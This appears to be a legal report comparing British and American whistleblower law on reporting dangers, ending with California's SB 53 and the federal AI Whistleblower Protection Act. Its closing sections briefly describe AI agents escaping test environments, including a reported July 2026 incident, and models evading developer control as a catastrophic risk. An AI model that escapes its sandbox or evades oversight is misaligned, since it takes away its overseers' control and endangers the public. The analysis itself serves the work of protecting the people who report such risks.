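But an employee who overlooks precautions can lose their case. In *Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting* (2022), an employer dismissed a man who stayed away from work early in the Covid pandemic. According to Personnel Today, the Court of Appeal upheld the tribunal's finding that his belief in a danger at the workplace was unreasonable, since staff could easily keep their distance there and the company had taken measures against infection. He genuinely feared the virus, but in the world in general. An employer could answer a report under ground (d) in the same way, by proving that the worker knew about safeguards and ignored them.

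### "Tends to show"

The worker need only reasonably believe that the information tends to show danger. In *Babula*, Lord Justice Wall pointed out that Parliament had chosen "tends to show" and not "shows". Lewis and Bowers explain that this matters because a worker usually sees only part of the evidence, and the Act is meant to bring that part to someone who can investigate the rest.

Under this wording, the worker doesn't have to prove that anybody is in danger, or even believe that the information proves it. One abnormal reading from a pressure valve may tend to show that a boiler is dangerous, even if a faulty gauge could also explain it. Once the worker had tested the gauge and found it broken, the reading would no longer tend to show this, at least from her point of view.

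### The public interest

Section 43B originally did not mention the public interest. In *Parkins v Sodexho* (2002), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that an employee's complaint about a breach of his own employment contract could qualify, and people with private disputes began to bring whistleblowing claims. Parliament responded in 2013 by requiring the worker to reasonably believe that the disclosure "is made in the public interest". It also dropped good faith as a condition of protection, so a worker who reports out of dislike for her manager can still qualify.

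The Court of Appeal explained the public interest test in *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017). Mr Nurmohamed ran the Mayfair office of a London estate agency. He told two directors that he thought the company was overstating its costs by millions of pounds, which cut the commission of about 100 senior managers, including him. The company dismissed him, and he won his whistleblowing claim. The court accepted that he was mainly worried about his own pay, but held that the tribunal could reasonably find the test met because he also had the other managers in mind.

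Lord Justice Underhill set out four considerations:

- how many people the matter affects
- which of their interests it affects, and how badly
- whether the wrongdoing is deliberate
- who the alleged wrongdoer is

He added that the public interest need not be the worker's main motive, and that she can justify her belief with reasons that occurred to her only afterwards. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, gives much the same factors. It says an issue is more likely to qualify if it is serious or if the employer is large, influential or well known.

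A report of danger to the public passes the public interest test fairly easily. A report of danger to the worker alone is harder, but *Morgan v Royal Mencap Society* (2016) shows that it may still pass. Ms Morgan complained that her cramped working area was making an injured knee worse. The tribunal struck out her claim because it saw no public interest, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal reversed that decision. The judge held that it was at least arguable that she reasonably thought the public would care how a charity treated its staff, and that a tribunal should hear her evidence before deciding.

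Two exclusions apply even when the report meets every part of the test. A disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits a crime by making it. HSE gives the example of a breach of the Official Secrets Act, which evaluators in government need to keep in mind. A disclosure also does not qualify if the information is covered by legal privilege and the person making it learned the information while giving legal advice.

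### Two readings of "likely to be endangered"

A worker who reports a future danger must reasonably believe that the information tends to show that somebody's health or safety "is likely to be endangered". Another part of *Kraus* is the leading authority on "likely". Mr Kraus was a consultant advising a company on a reorganization. According to Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures*, he told a director that the planned redundancies could breach employment law and expose the company to claims. The company ended his contract, citing his appearance, demeanour and lack of enthusiasm.

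The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that his warning did not qualify. According to Personnel Today's *This week's case round-up*, "likely" required more than a possibility or risk that the employer might break the law. The information had to tend to show that a breach was probable, or more probable than not. *Babula* overruled *Kraus* on mistakes of law but not on this point. In 2010 the tribunal was similarly strict in the case of a Marks & Spencer employee who objected to proposed changes to redundancy terms. Employment Cases Update's *Goode v Marks & Spencer Plc* (2010) reports that the tribunal concluded nobody could reasonably believe his information tended to show a likely breach.

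Both cases were about legal obligations. Applied to ground (d), the *Kraus* standard could mean either of two things:

- **The harm reading:** it must be more probable than not that somebody will be hurt.
- **The exposure reading:** it must be more probable than not that somebody will be exposed to a danger, even if the danger will probably not hurt them.

Suppose a hospital plans to open a balcony to patients next month. A maintenance worker reports that the railing is loose, and he thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that a patient will fall this year. His report does not qualify on the harm reading, because patients probably won't fall. It does qualify on the exposure reading, because patients will almost certainly use the balcony and be in danger when they do. If the hospital had only discussed opening the balcony and would probably decide against it, his report would fail on either reading,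 much as Mr Kraus's did.

The best argument for the harm reading comes from older safety law. The Factories Act 1961 restricted the lifting of loads likely to cause injury, and in *Bailey v Rolls-Royce (1971) Limited* (1984) the Court of Appeal took this to mean that injury must be "more probable than not". An employer could also argue that Parliament would not have chosen "likely" in section 43B if a potential for harm were enough, since section 100 in one place protects employees who raise "potentially harmful" circumstances.

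The wording of section 43B still fairly clearly favors the exposure reading. *Bailey* was about a likely injury, whereas ground (d) is about people being endangered, which means being put at risk of harm. For the environment, in ground (e), Parliament instead used "damaged", a word for harm rather than risk. The past and present tenses in ground (d) also make little sense on the harm reading. In ordinary English, a patient who leaned on the railing and walked away unhurt "has been" endangered, and it would be strange if "endangered" meant something much more demanding only when applied to the future.

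The present tense also means that many workers don't have to rely on the word "likely". Once patients start using the balcony, their safety "is being" endangered, so the *Kraus* standard doesn't apply. The employer could still argue that the risk was too small to call a danger.

It is also uncertain whether "likely" must mean more than 50 percent, since British courts vary its meaning with the context. Section 129 of the same Act lets an employee claim interim relief, a temporary order that continues the employment until the full hearing, if the claim is likely to succeed. The Employment Tribunal's *Mr Ashley South v World of Books Grove Limited* repeats the established interpretation of "likely" in that section, "a pretty good chance of success", which is if anything stricter than *Kraus*. In disability law, the House of Lords set a lower threshold in *SCA Packaging v Boyle* (2009), cited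 in the Employment Tribunal's *Mr D Miles v Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency*, by treating as likely anything that "could well happen". A claimant could argue that a law meant to provide early warnings should use the disability meaning. A tribunal would probably feel bound by *Kraus*, but on the exposure reading, accepting it usually wouldn't defeat the claim.

### What the decided cases support

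No appellate court appears to have chosen between the two readings. The decisions that come closest fit the exposure reading better, although nobody seems to have argued the point in them.

In *Fincham v HM Prison Service* (2002), an employee told her employer that she was under pressure and stress. The Employment Appeal Tribunal could not see how this was anything other than a statement that her health was being endangered, or at least was likely to be. It did not ask how probable it was that she would become ill. (She made the complaint before 2013, so she did not have to show a public interest.)

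Many of the reported pandemic cases concern employees who stayed away or refused an instruction. Murrell's *Employment Tribunal cases considering the risks posed by the COVID pandemic* describes one who won after refusing an instruction because of the risk of infection. Mr Rodgers, who lost, was also in this group. These employees usually rely on section 100 instead of ground (d), and parts of section 100 require a belief in "serious and imminent" danger. Ground (d) has no such words, so a worker who reports a danger faces a lower threshold than one who walks out because of it.

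Claims based on reports often combine the two sections. In *Mr B Hamilton v Solomon and Wu Ltd* (2017), the Employment Tribunal had to consider both ground (d) and a separate health and safety claim about the same dismissal. Combined claims make it hard to find a result based on ground (d) alone.

*Best v Embark on Raw* (2021) comes fairly close to testing whether a reported danger must be more likely than not to cause harm. A tribunal upheld the whistleblowing claim of a pet food shop assistant who had complained about Covid precautions at work. The chance that any particular colleague or customer would catch the virus and become seriously ill must have been far below half. If the law required harm to be more likely than not, her complaints should have failed as reports of a future danger, and so should almost every other warning about infection in a workplace. The decision binds no other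 tribunal, but it is hard to believe that Parliament meant to leave those warnings unprotected.

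## Testing a report against "substantial and specific danger"

In Britain, a danger to one person is enough for a report to be protected. For an American federal employee, the danger must be both "substantial" and "specific", and some warnings that a British tribunal might well have accepted have failed that test.

The contractor statutes and the New York and Illinois laws borrow the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from federal civil service law. Judges who read those laws are likely to look at federal employees' cases, where most of the argument about the phrase's meaning has taken place. The Merit Systems Protection Board and the Federal Circuit decided most of those cases. The Board is an agency that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal and other punishments, and the Federal Circuit is the appeals court that reviewed nearly all of the Board's whistleblower decisions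 from 1982 to 2012.

### What Congress wrote

Section 2302(b)(8) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code forbids officials to take, withhold or threaten a personnel action, such as a dismissal or a promotion, because of "any disclosure of information" that an employee or job applicant "reasonably believes evidences" one of these:

- a breach of any law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement
- gross waste of public money
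- abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The employee may report the danger to anyone, including a newspaper, unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for defense or foreign affairs. The Supreme Court read the first exception narrowly in 2015, in the case of an air marshal, Robert MacLean.

The danger item dates from the *Civil Service Reform Act of 1978*, the first statute to protect federal whistleblowers. The item's wording has not changed since, though Congress has rewritten much of the text around it. The 1978 Act protected "a disclosure" against action taken "as a reprisal" and listed "mismanagement" among the wrongs an employee could report. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protected "any disclosure", raised "mismanagement" to "gross mismanagement", and replaced "as a reprisal for"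 with "because of", so that employees no longer had to prove that an official meant to punish them.

Congress passed the 1989 Act because it was disappointed with the first law. In 1984 the Board reported that the law had not increased the number of whistleblowers, and that a growing share of employees who saw wrongdoing kept quiet for fear of reprisal. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs recalled this in its report *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* (2012) and complained that the Federal Circuit had since narrowed the 1989 Act too. The bill the committee recommended became law that November as Congress' *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*. It overturned several of the court's rulings, wrote a test for "reasonably believes" into the statute and added a rule about policy disagreements.

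### What the two adjectives exclude

The statute defines neither "substantial" nor "specific". Courts rely on two examples from the Senate committee report on the 1978 Act, which the Federal Circuit quoted in *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008). A Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate would be protected, but an Environmental Protection Agency employee who criticizes the agency in general terms for doing too little to protect the environment would not.

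The EPA employee may be describing the larger danger, but the complaint does not identify anything that someone could inspect or repair. The engineer's allegation does, even though the reactor has not overheated and may never overheat. The same 1978 report listed "the nuclear engineer who questions the safety of certain nuclear plants" among the people who deserved protection, so the committee evidently did not expect employees to wait for an accident or prove that one was coming.

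"Specific" excludes general criticism. In *Sazinski v. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (1997), the Board stated the rule that an employee is not protected for revealing a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing. "Substantial" excludes negligible dangers. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs observed in 2012 that a report of danger must concern more than *de minimis*, or trivial, wrongdoing. The wording is awkward because a danger need not involve wrongdoing, but the point about scale is clear.

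### The chief of the Park Police

The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, who became chief of the United States Park Police in February 2002. The force patrols federal parks, monuments and parkways around Washington. In 2003 the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for the force, and Chambers believed this left too few officers to keep the public safe. She said so to a *Washington Post* reporter on 20 November. On 2 December, the day the *Post* published its article, she wrote much the same to a staff member of the House subcommittee that handles the Interior Department's budget.

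That evening her supervisor, Donald Murphy, told her to give no more interviews without clearance. Three days later he put her on leave, and on 17 December he proposed to dismiss her on six charges of misconduct. The second charge accused her of making public remarks about security on the National Mall, in parks and on parkways, and the third of disclosing budget deliberations to the reporter. The others concerned contacting the House staffer, lobbying, disobeying instructions and bypassing the chain of command. The department dismissed her in July 2004.

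An administrative judge, who hears the Board's cases first, rejected two of the charges but upheld the dismissal, and the Board agreed in 2006. It treated her complaint as a disagreement with the people who set the budget and held that such a disagreement is protected only if the policy is so bad that reasonable people could not debate it.

The Federal Circuit rejected this reasoning in 2008. The Board had taken its test from the law on gross mismanagement, which is a separate item in the statute. The court saw why the Board had been tempted. Any decision about police funding balances one risk against another, so almost every such decision "could potentially be said to create a risk". But the court did not think that Congress had meant to treat all dangers of this kind as matters of policy. The Board should have asked, as a separate question, whether Chambers had disclosed a danger. To answer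 it, the court told the Board to consider:

- how likely the danger is to result in harm
- when the harm may occur
- what the harm would be

The first two factors bear on whether the danger is specific, and the third on whether it is substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify, and harm in the near future counts much more than harm in the distant future.

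The factors proved difficult to apply. In 2009 the Board's two sitting members both upheld the dismissal, but for different reasons. One thought some of her statements were protected but the department would have dismissed her even without them, while the other thought none were protected.

When the case returned to the Federal Circuit, the court ruled on a single sentence of the article (*Chambers v. Department of Interior*, 2010). Chambers had said that accidents were up on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where often only two officers were on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that this disclosure was protected because accidents are a serious danger to the public, she had named the consequence and its cause, and the accidents had already happened, so the likelihood of harm was not in doubt. The department had based its second charge entirely on one group of remarks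 that included this sentence, so the whole charge failed.

The court did not protect Chambers's disclosure of the budget figure behind the third charge. She had told the reporter that she had asked for $8 million more for the following year. Her lawyers argued that the figure was part of one overall disclosure, that a lack of money caused a shortage of officers, which caused danger. The court replied that she had alleged no danger in connection with the figure itself, and the third charge stood.

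In January 2011, more than seven years after the article, the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the department to cancel her leave and dismissal (*Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, 2011). The department had not shown by clear and convincing evidence, as the law requires, that it would have taken the same actions without her protected disclosures.

### Her statements one by one

The 2011 decision is the most useful guide to "substantial and specific danger" because the Board ruled separately on each of Chambers's remaining remarks. She made them all within a few weeks, about the same shortage of officers, so the differences in outcome come almost entirely from how much information each one contained.

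| What Chambers said | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers instead of four | yes | the harm had happened, and she gave the cause |
| With officers diverted to the monuments, residents complained of drug dealers taking over smaller parks | yes | a serious consequence that she said had already followed |
| Two officers on another parkway had to ignore drunk drivers, because an arrest would take both off the road | yes | it identified the cause of a danger that already existed |
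| Officers worked 12-hour shifts with few bathroom breaks | no | no example of fatigue affecting public safety |
| She feared that someone would be hurt or killed in a park, or that police would miss something at a monument | no | vague, with no facts behind the fear |
| The staffing crisis would "almost surely" cost lives or a national monument | no | too speculative, with nothing by which to judge the prediction |
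| She had asked for $8 million more for the next year | no | a budget figure that disclosed no danger |

The Federal Circuit decided the first and last rows and the Merit Systems Protection Board decided the others.

The Board found it enough that officers had already let suspected drunk drivers go, because a reasonable person would see that as a substantial danger to everyone else on the road. Chambers did not claim that any of these drivers had hit anybody. An employee can therefore report a present danger before it causes an injury, much as a British worker can by relying on the words "is being endangered".

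General statements also did better when specific ones supported them. "There's not enough of us to go around" would probably have failed alone, but the Board protected it as a summary of what she had said about the parks. It also protected her remark that people on the parkways were in jeopardy, which summarized the point about drunk drivers. The Board found no such support for her fear of a death in the parks, because it did not think an increase in drug dealing was a reasonable basis for predicting that a visitor or employee would be hurt or killed.

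One can fairly object that this gives the gravest warnings the least protection. A police chief can cite records of accidents and drug dealing, but an attack on a monument may have no precedent. The Board partly answered this objection by accepting that there might be a staffing level below which a prediction of harm would be reasonable, but nothing Chambers had written indicated that she believed the force had reached it. If she had described which posts at which monument stood empty, and for how long, the same prediction might have qualified. She was also luckier than others may be, because she had mixed her fears with hard facts and needed only some of her statements to qualify.

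### Danger before anyone is hurt

Employees who can point to an injury usually have little trouble meeting this standard. The Federal Circuit described two examples in a footnote to its 2010 opinion. In *Wojcicki v. Department of the Air Force* (1996), an employee said that sandblasting had made him cough up blood and that other workers faced similar hazards. In *Woodworth v. Department of the Navy* (2007), an employee who worked with dismantled missiles reported that the blast residue contained toxic and carcinogenic substances, and that he already suffered from irritation and sinus infections. The Board accepted both reports, although in *Woodworth* it decided only that the allegations were enough for the case to proceed.

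Soon after the first *Chambers* ruling, the Merit Systems Protection Board considered the case of Wadhwa, a medical professional who had complained about security at his hospital. He connected the security gaps to at least two incidents in which patients had threatened him or a colleague with serious injury. The administrative judge had found the danger specific but had not decided whether it was substantial. The Board held that the prospect of bodily injury to staff was serious enough. These three cases also show that "public" health or safety can include the health of an agency's own workers, at least in cases the Board decides.

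Two other cases in the footnote involved no reported injury. In *Braga v. Department of the Army* (1992), a designer of body armor complained that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than the threat level he had been told to design for, so soldiers who relied on the armor would be in grave danger. The Board protected his complaint. In *Johnston v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2008), an employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a proposal to transfer responsibility for safety to people without the right education or experience. The Federal Circuit held that the employee's allegations were detailed enough to give the Board jurisdiction, which is an easier test than winning the case.

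By contrast, the Federal Circuit held in *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999) that reporting a danger "only potentially arising in the future" is not protected. Read literally, that rule would have denied protection to both the armor designer and the nuclear employee. The court restated the rule in 2008, but under the factors it then set out, whether a future danger qualifies is a matter of degree. Two years later it described the successful cases as those with evidence of past harm or of "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm".

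In the cases that succeed although no one has been hurt, the flaw could clearly lead to harm without a chain of unlikely events. Soldiers who wear armor in a minefield will sometimes step on mines, and a weapons convoy depends on its safety managers every time it moves. Chambers's prediction about the monuments was less direct, since a reader had to imagine the attacker, the method and the moment at which an extra officer would have made the difference.

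It is less clear whether a very grave harm can make up for a low likelihood. The 2008 opinion suggests it cannot, because the statute requires a danger to be both substantial and specific, and severity counts only toward "substantial." Under that approach, a report of a disaster that would happen only under improbable conditions would not be protected, however many people the disaster would kill. But the Senate's example of a protected report concerned an inadequate reactor cooling system, and a reactor accident is improbable in any given year. A safeguard against rare events is defective if it will not work when one happens. The better reading is probably that the court's factors should be weighed together, so that a report of a serious flaw in such a safeguard can qualify without proof that an accident is imminent. None of these decisions directly adopts this reading, and an employer could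 quote the word "improbable" against it.

### What the employee may reasonably believe

The employee does not have to be right about the danger. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the Board must ask whether a "disinterested observer" could reasonably conclude that the government's actions show a listed wrong or danger. This observer is assumed to know the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily have found out. The Federal Circuit had used this test since *Lachance v. White* (1999), and Congress wrote it into the statute in 2012.

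The court in *Lachance* also said that a judge must begin by presuming that officials act properly and lawfully, and that only "irrefragable proof", meaning proof that nobody could refute, would overcome the presumption. Under that standard, an employee would have needed certainty to show a reasonable belief. The Board refused to apply the standard on remand in 2003, and the Federal Circuit disavowed it in 2004. Congress also disliked it, and the 2012 Act prevented its return by letting an employee rebut any such presumption with substantial evidence, which can be less than a preponderance. The presumption should matter less to someone who reports danger, since officials can behave properly and still leave a hazard in place.

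A British tribunal asks what the worker believed and then whether the belief was reasonable. The American federal test starts with an imaginary observer who knows what the employee knows, so the employee's expertise still counts. In *Chambers*, the Federal Circuit relied on Chambers's experience in public safety and her familiarity with the areas she policed. It also helped that Murphy had acknowledged that a change in highway patrols could affect traffic safety. The observer is also assumed to know "readily ascertainable" facts, which counts against an employee who skips an easy check. Motive does not matter, so a grudge against a supervisor doesn't remove protection.

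The observer must also be able to conclude that "the actions of the Government" show the danger. An agency can cite that wording, as well as the *Aviles* ruling, against an evaluator whose report concerned only a private lab's conduct.

### Danger and policy disagreement

Most decisions that create danger are lawful, and many are matters of judgment, such as how many officers to hire or how often to inspect a factory. Managers could not make these decisions if every subordinate who disagreed became a protected whistleblower. But an employee who sees a lawful decision putting people at risk has no violation to report, so any claim to protection must rest on the danger alone.

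At a Senate hearing in 2003, the Senior Executives Association, which represents senior career officials, warned that a broader statute might protect employees who merely disagreed with their managers' lawful policies. Congress addressed this concern in 2012, and Title 5 of the U.S. Code now excludes from its definition of "disclosure" any communication about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority", unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication shows a violation, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger.

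The exception to the exclusion for policy decisions covers every protected subject. An employee who reasonably believes she is reporting a listed danger keeps her protection, and without that belief she would not be protected even if the exclusion did not exist. The amendment therefore seems to have removed very little protection. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs called it a narrow limitation, aimed at "general philosophical or policy disagreements", and wrote that evidence of danger is protected whether or not it arguably relates to a policy decision. It added that the reasonable-belief test also governs the exception, so an employee who is reasonably mistaken about whether the exception applies is still protected. In *Standley v. MSPB*, the Federal Circuit stated the rule in the statute's terms. The contractor statutes have no equivalent exclusion, though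 a company could still argue that an employee had disclosed only an opinion, not a danger.

Suppose a federal food agency cuts its inspections of poultry plants from once a week to once a month. An inspector who writes that monthly inspections are irresponsible has stated a policy disagreement. If she writes that two plants have shipped contaminated birds since the change, and that weekly visits would have caught both batches, she has reported a danger caused by the policy. She can also ask for the old schedule back in the same letter, but she cannot expect a judge to infer the contamination if she leaves it out.

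A report on a grave subject can still fail the test. In a case described in a Merit Systems Protection Board order, an employee had given management his opinions on SABRS3, part of a program of satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The administrative judge treated these opinions as a policy dispute and rejected his claim that he had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. The judge's view is not binding in other cases, but it fits the pattern of the *Chambers* decisions.

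### Whether the Board is there to decide

A federal employee also needs a functioning Board, which must have two members to rule on appeals from administrative judges' decisions. It had fewer than two from January 2017 to March 2022, and again from the spring of 2025, after President Trump removed one member, Cathy Harris, and another retired. The Senate confirmed a new member that October, allowing the Board to resume ruling on appeals. In December 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Harris's removal. The Board judges complaints against the executive branch, and the ruling left it less independent of that branch than Congress intended.

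Administrative judges still hear cases when the Board lacks a quorum, and an employee who loses can go straight to a court of appeals. An employee who wins may have to wait, because the agency can ask the Board to review the decision and the Board cannot rule until it has a quorum. Since 2012, employees have also been able to take whistleblower appeals to federal appeals courts other than the Federal Circuit, an option Congress made permanent in 2018. Those courts do not have to follow the Federal Circuit's reading of "substantial and specific danger." None of this affects people who sue under New York law. Employees of contractors complain to an inspector general and can then sue in federal district court.

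### The evaluator's memo

The evaluator in New York, or one whose employer holds a federal contract, would have to show that an open network connection is a substantial and specific danger. Her memo is specific in the ordinary sense, since it names the connection, the agents and the tests, and that already gives her a stronger case than the EPA critic had.

Likelihood is her weakest point. No agent has used the connection, and she cannot say how probable it is that one will. The company would compare her to Chambers, who worried that her officers might miss something at a monument, while she would compare herself to the employee in *Johnston*, who objected to the loss of a safeguard before there had been an accident. Her comparison is much stronger if the memo explains that the agents are being tested for their ability to break into computers, which makes the path from the flaw to the harm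 short, and that something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and reached Hugging Face.

Timing favors her because the tests are still running. To show the nature of the harm, the memo should mention the risk to hospitals, as in London. A disinterested observer would also expect her to have checked for a second firewall.

A government tester who sent the same memo might also have to prove that the agency acted in reprisal. Federal law protects reports made in the normal course of an employee's duties, but it adds this requirement if the employee's principal job is to "regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing." Congress had auditors and investigators in mind. An AI evaluator measures what models can do, which is not obviously the same as investigating wrongdoing, and a fault she discovers in the test network may have nothing to do with the results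 she was hired to produce.

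## How AI-specific laws and bills define the danger

Congress wrote the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in 1978 to protect civil servants. Lawmakers have since adapted it in different ways for people who work on AI. California added a minimum amount of harm. The leading federal bill sets no minimum and adds danger to national security, but it protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, which is not quite the same as protecting reports of the danger itself.

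### SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026, after the governor approved it on 29 September 2025. SB 53 contains the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which puts duties on AI developers, and a new Labor Code chapter that protects their staff. Both apply only to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

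Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee for a report, or to adopt a policy or contract that prevents one. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses one of two things:

- what the developer is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public's health or safety, and that danger arises from a catastrophic risk
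- the developer has violated the Transparency Act

The ground that covers violations does not require a minimum level of harm. An employee who knows that the company has published a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk can rely on that ground even if the model turns out to be harmless.

The danger ground is much harder to meet. Section 1107 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of the company's shares does not count. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

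- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, and risks from other software to which the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. An employee who finds that a model explains how to make a nerve agent therefore needs some idea of whether similar instructions are already public.

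The wording on likelihood is less demanding. A "foreseeable and material" risk need not be probable or imminent, and the model need only contribute to the harm. But the employee must also show a specific and substantial danger, and a court that follows the federal cases will ask how likely the harm is and how soon it may come. Almost anyone would consider a risk of more than 50 deaths substantial, so the dispute will mostly be over whether the danger is specific. The employee could reply that the legislature was writing about risk, and that SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. No published decision seems to have settled the point.

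The $1 billion property figure gives employees limited help because they must still show a danger to public health or safety. An AI agent that could steal $2 billion from banks without anybody directing it would be a catastrophic risk under the definition, but a court may not regard the theft as such a danger. The figure is more useful for an attack on something like an electricity grid, where the damage also puts people in danger.

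The Labor Code chapter covers more models than the Transparency Act. The Act defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, while the Labor Code refers to any "foundation model", the statute's term for a general-purpose model of any size. The chapter can therefore protect an employee of a frontier developer who reports a danger from one of the developer's smaller models, but section 1107.1 does not protect someone at a start-up that has only trained small models.

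### Who may report under SB 53, and to whom

Only covered employees can use the danger ground, so it matters who counts as responsible for the risk of "critical safety incidents", which is unclear. Section 1107, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines the term to include unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes death, injury or property damage. Staff who guard the weights therefore have a good claim to be covered, as do those who test the models. The chapter does not mention contractors or former employees.

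A covered employee may report to any of four recipients:

- the California Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

The list leaves out journalists and the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the Transparency Act, that office receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents and must set up a way for members of the public to report them too. If an employee used the public route to report a danger, section 1107.1 might not cover the report.

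Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the reporter every month on what they have done, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. An employee needs a good-faith belief that there is a danger to use the channel, but must have reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The company may therefore have to accept an honest but poorly founded report that the law does not protect, which gives the employee a practical reason to stay anonymous.

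Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes a duty to notify all employees of these rights, but the statute requires notice only to covered employees. As under the contractor statutes, receiving a notice suggests that a person is covered.

Section 1107.1, as published on FindLaw, gives covered employees strong remedies. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the effect on other employees who might speak up when deciding whether to do so. An appeal does not suspend the order. Employees outside the definition keep their rights under Labor Code § 1102.5, which protects a billing engineer who reports a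 breach of the Transparency Act but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports on three subjects:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
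- "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a lapse in security that could potentially allow someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means

The bill groups the first two under the name "AI violation", which is as misleading as the British "relevant failure" because a failure to respond to danger need not break any law. LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) calls the coverage of such failures the bill's most important feature because it fills a gap in existing law.

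The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" creates a difficulty for the first person to raise the alarm. When the evaluator sends her memo about the open network connection, her managers may not know about the connection, so they have not yet failed to respond. If they dismissed her that afternoon, the company could argue that she had reported a danger, not a failure to respond to one. Her position improves once the tests continue after her memo, and her later report to a government office fits the wording well.

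She would have two answers even on the first day. The bill protects information about conduct that she "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation, and starting the tests without checking the network is arguably already a poor response to an obvious danger. It would also be perverse to protect the second warning but not the first. Most supporters of the bill seem to read it this way. For example, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report concerns at AI companies, counts the bill as meeting its best-practice standard on reports of danger. Congress could still easily remove the doubt by protecting reports of "a substantial and specific danger, or a failure to respond to one".

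The bill covers a danger that AI "may pose", which is looser wording on likelihood than New York's requirement that an activity "poses" a substantial and specific danger. A court could treat the difference as deliberate or decide that "specific" still rules out remote possibilities.

Adding national security extends the danger ground to harms that do not directly threaten anyone's health. If a foreign intelligence service were using a company's model to translate stolen military plans, an employee could report the company's inaction without explaining who might be hurt. The ground for security lapses requires no danger at all, but it covers only faults that could let a person acquire the technology. A flaw that lets an AI agent escape its test environment therefore qualifies only if a person could also use it to acquire the technology.

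The bill also protects a much wider range of people than SB 53. It defines an employer as almost any business that pays someone for work, although The Legal 500 describes it as covering staff of AI companies. A nurse who reported that her hospital was doing nothing about dangerous advice from an AI triage system would be covered. The bill would also protect contractors and former employees but, as AIWI notes, no one else. An unpaid adviser would be excluded because the work must be paid.

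Permitted recipients include regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, and supervisors and colleagues with authority to act, but not journalists. The bill protects only a "lawful act", so it would not excuse disclosing classified information to someone not cleared to receive it.

An employee would complain first to the Secretary of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary had not issued a final decision after 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not require arbitration first. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Coons, 2025) cited restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a main reason for the bill.

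Some of the bill's supporters want stronger protections. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, argues that the definition of an AI violation should include a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols. That would help an employee who can show that the company skipped a promised test but cannot yet show that skipping it was dangerous. SB 53 already does this for the largest developers' published frameworks. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), written with another nonprofit, CARMA, would have the law presume retaliation if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report. It would also forbid retaliation through a worker's immigration status, which matters at companies that employ many people on visas.

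### The bill's progress through Congress

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. On 10 June 2025, a group of public interest organizations wrote to Senate leaders urging them to pass the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. The organizations argued that whistleblowers are often the first to notice dangerous conduct that may not yet be illegal.

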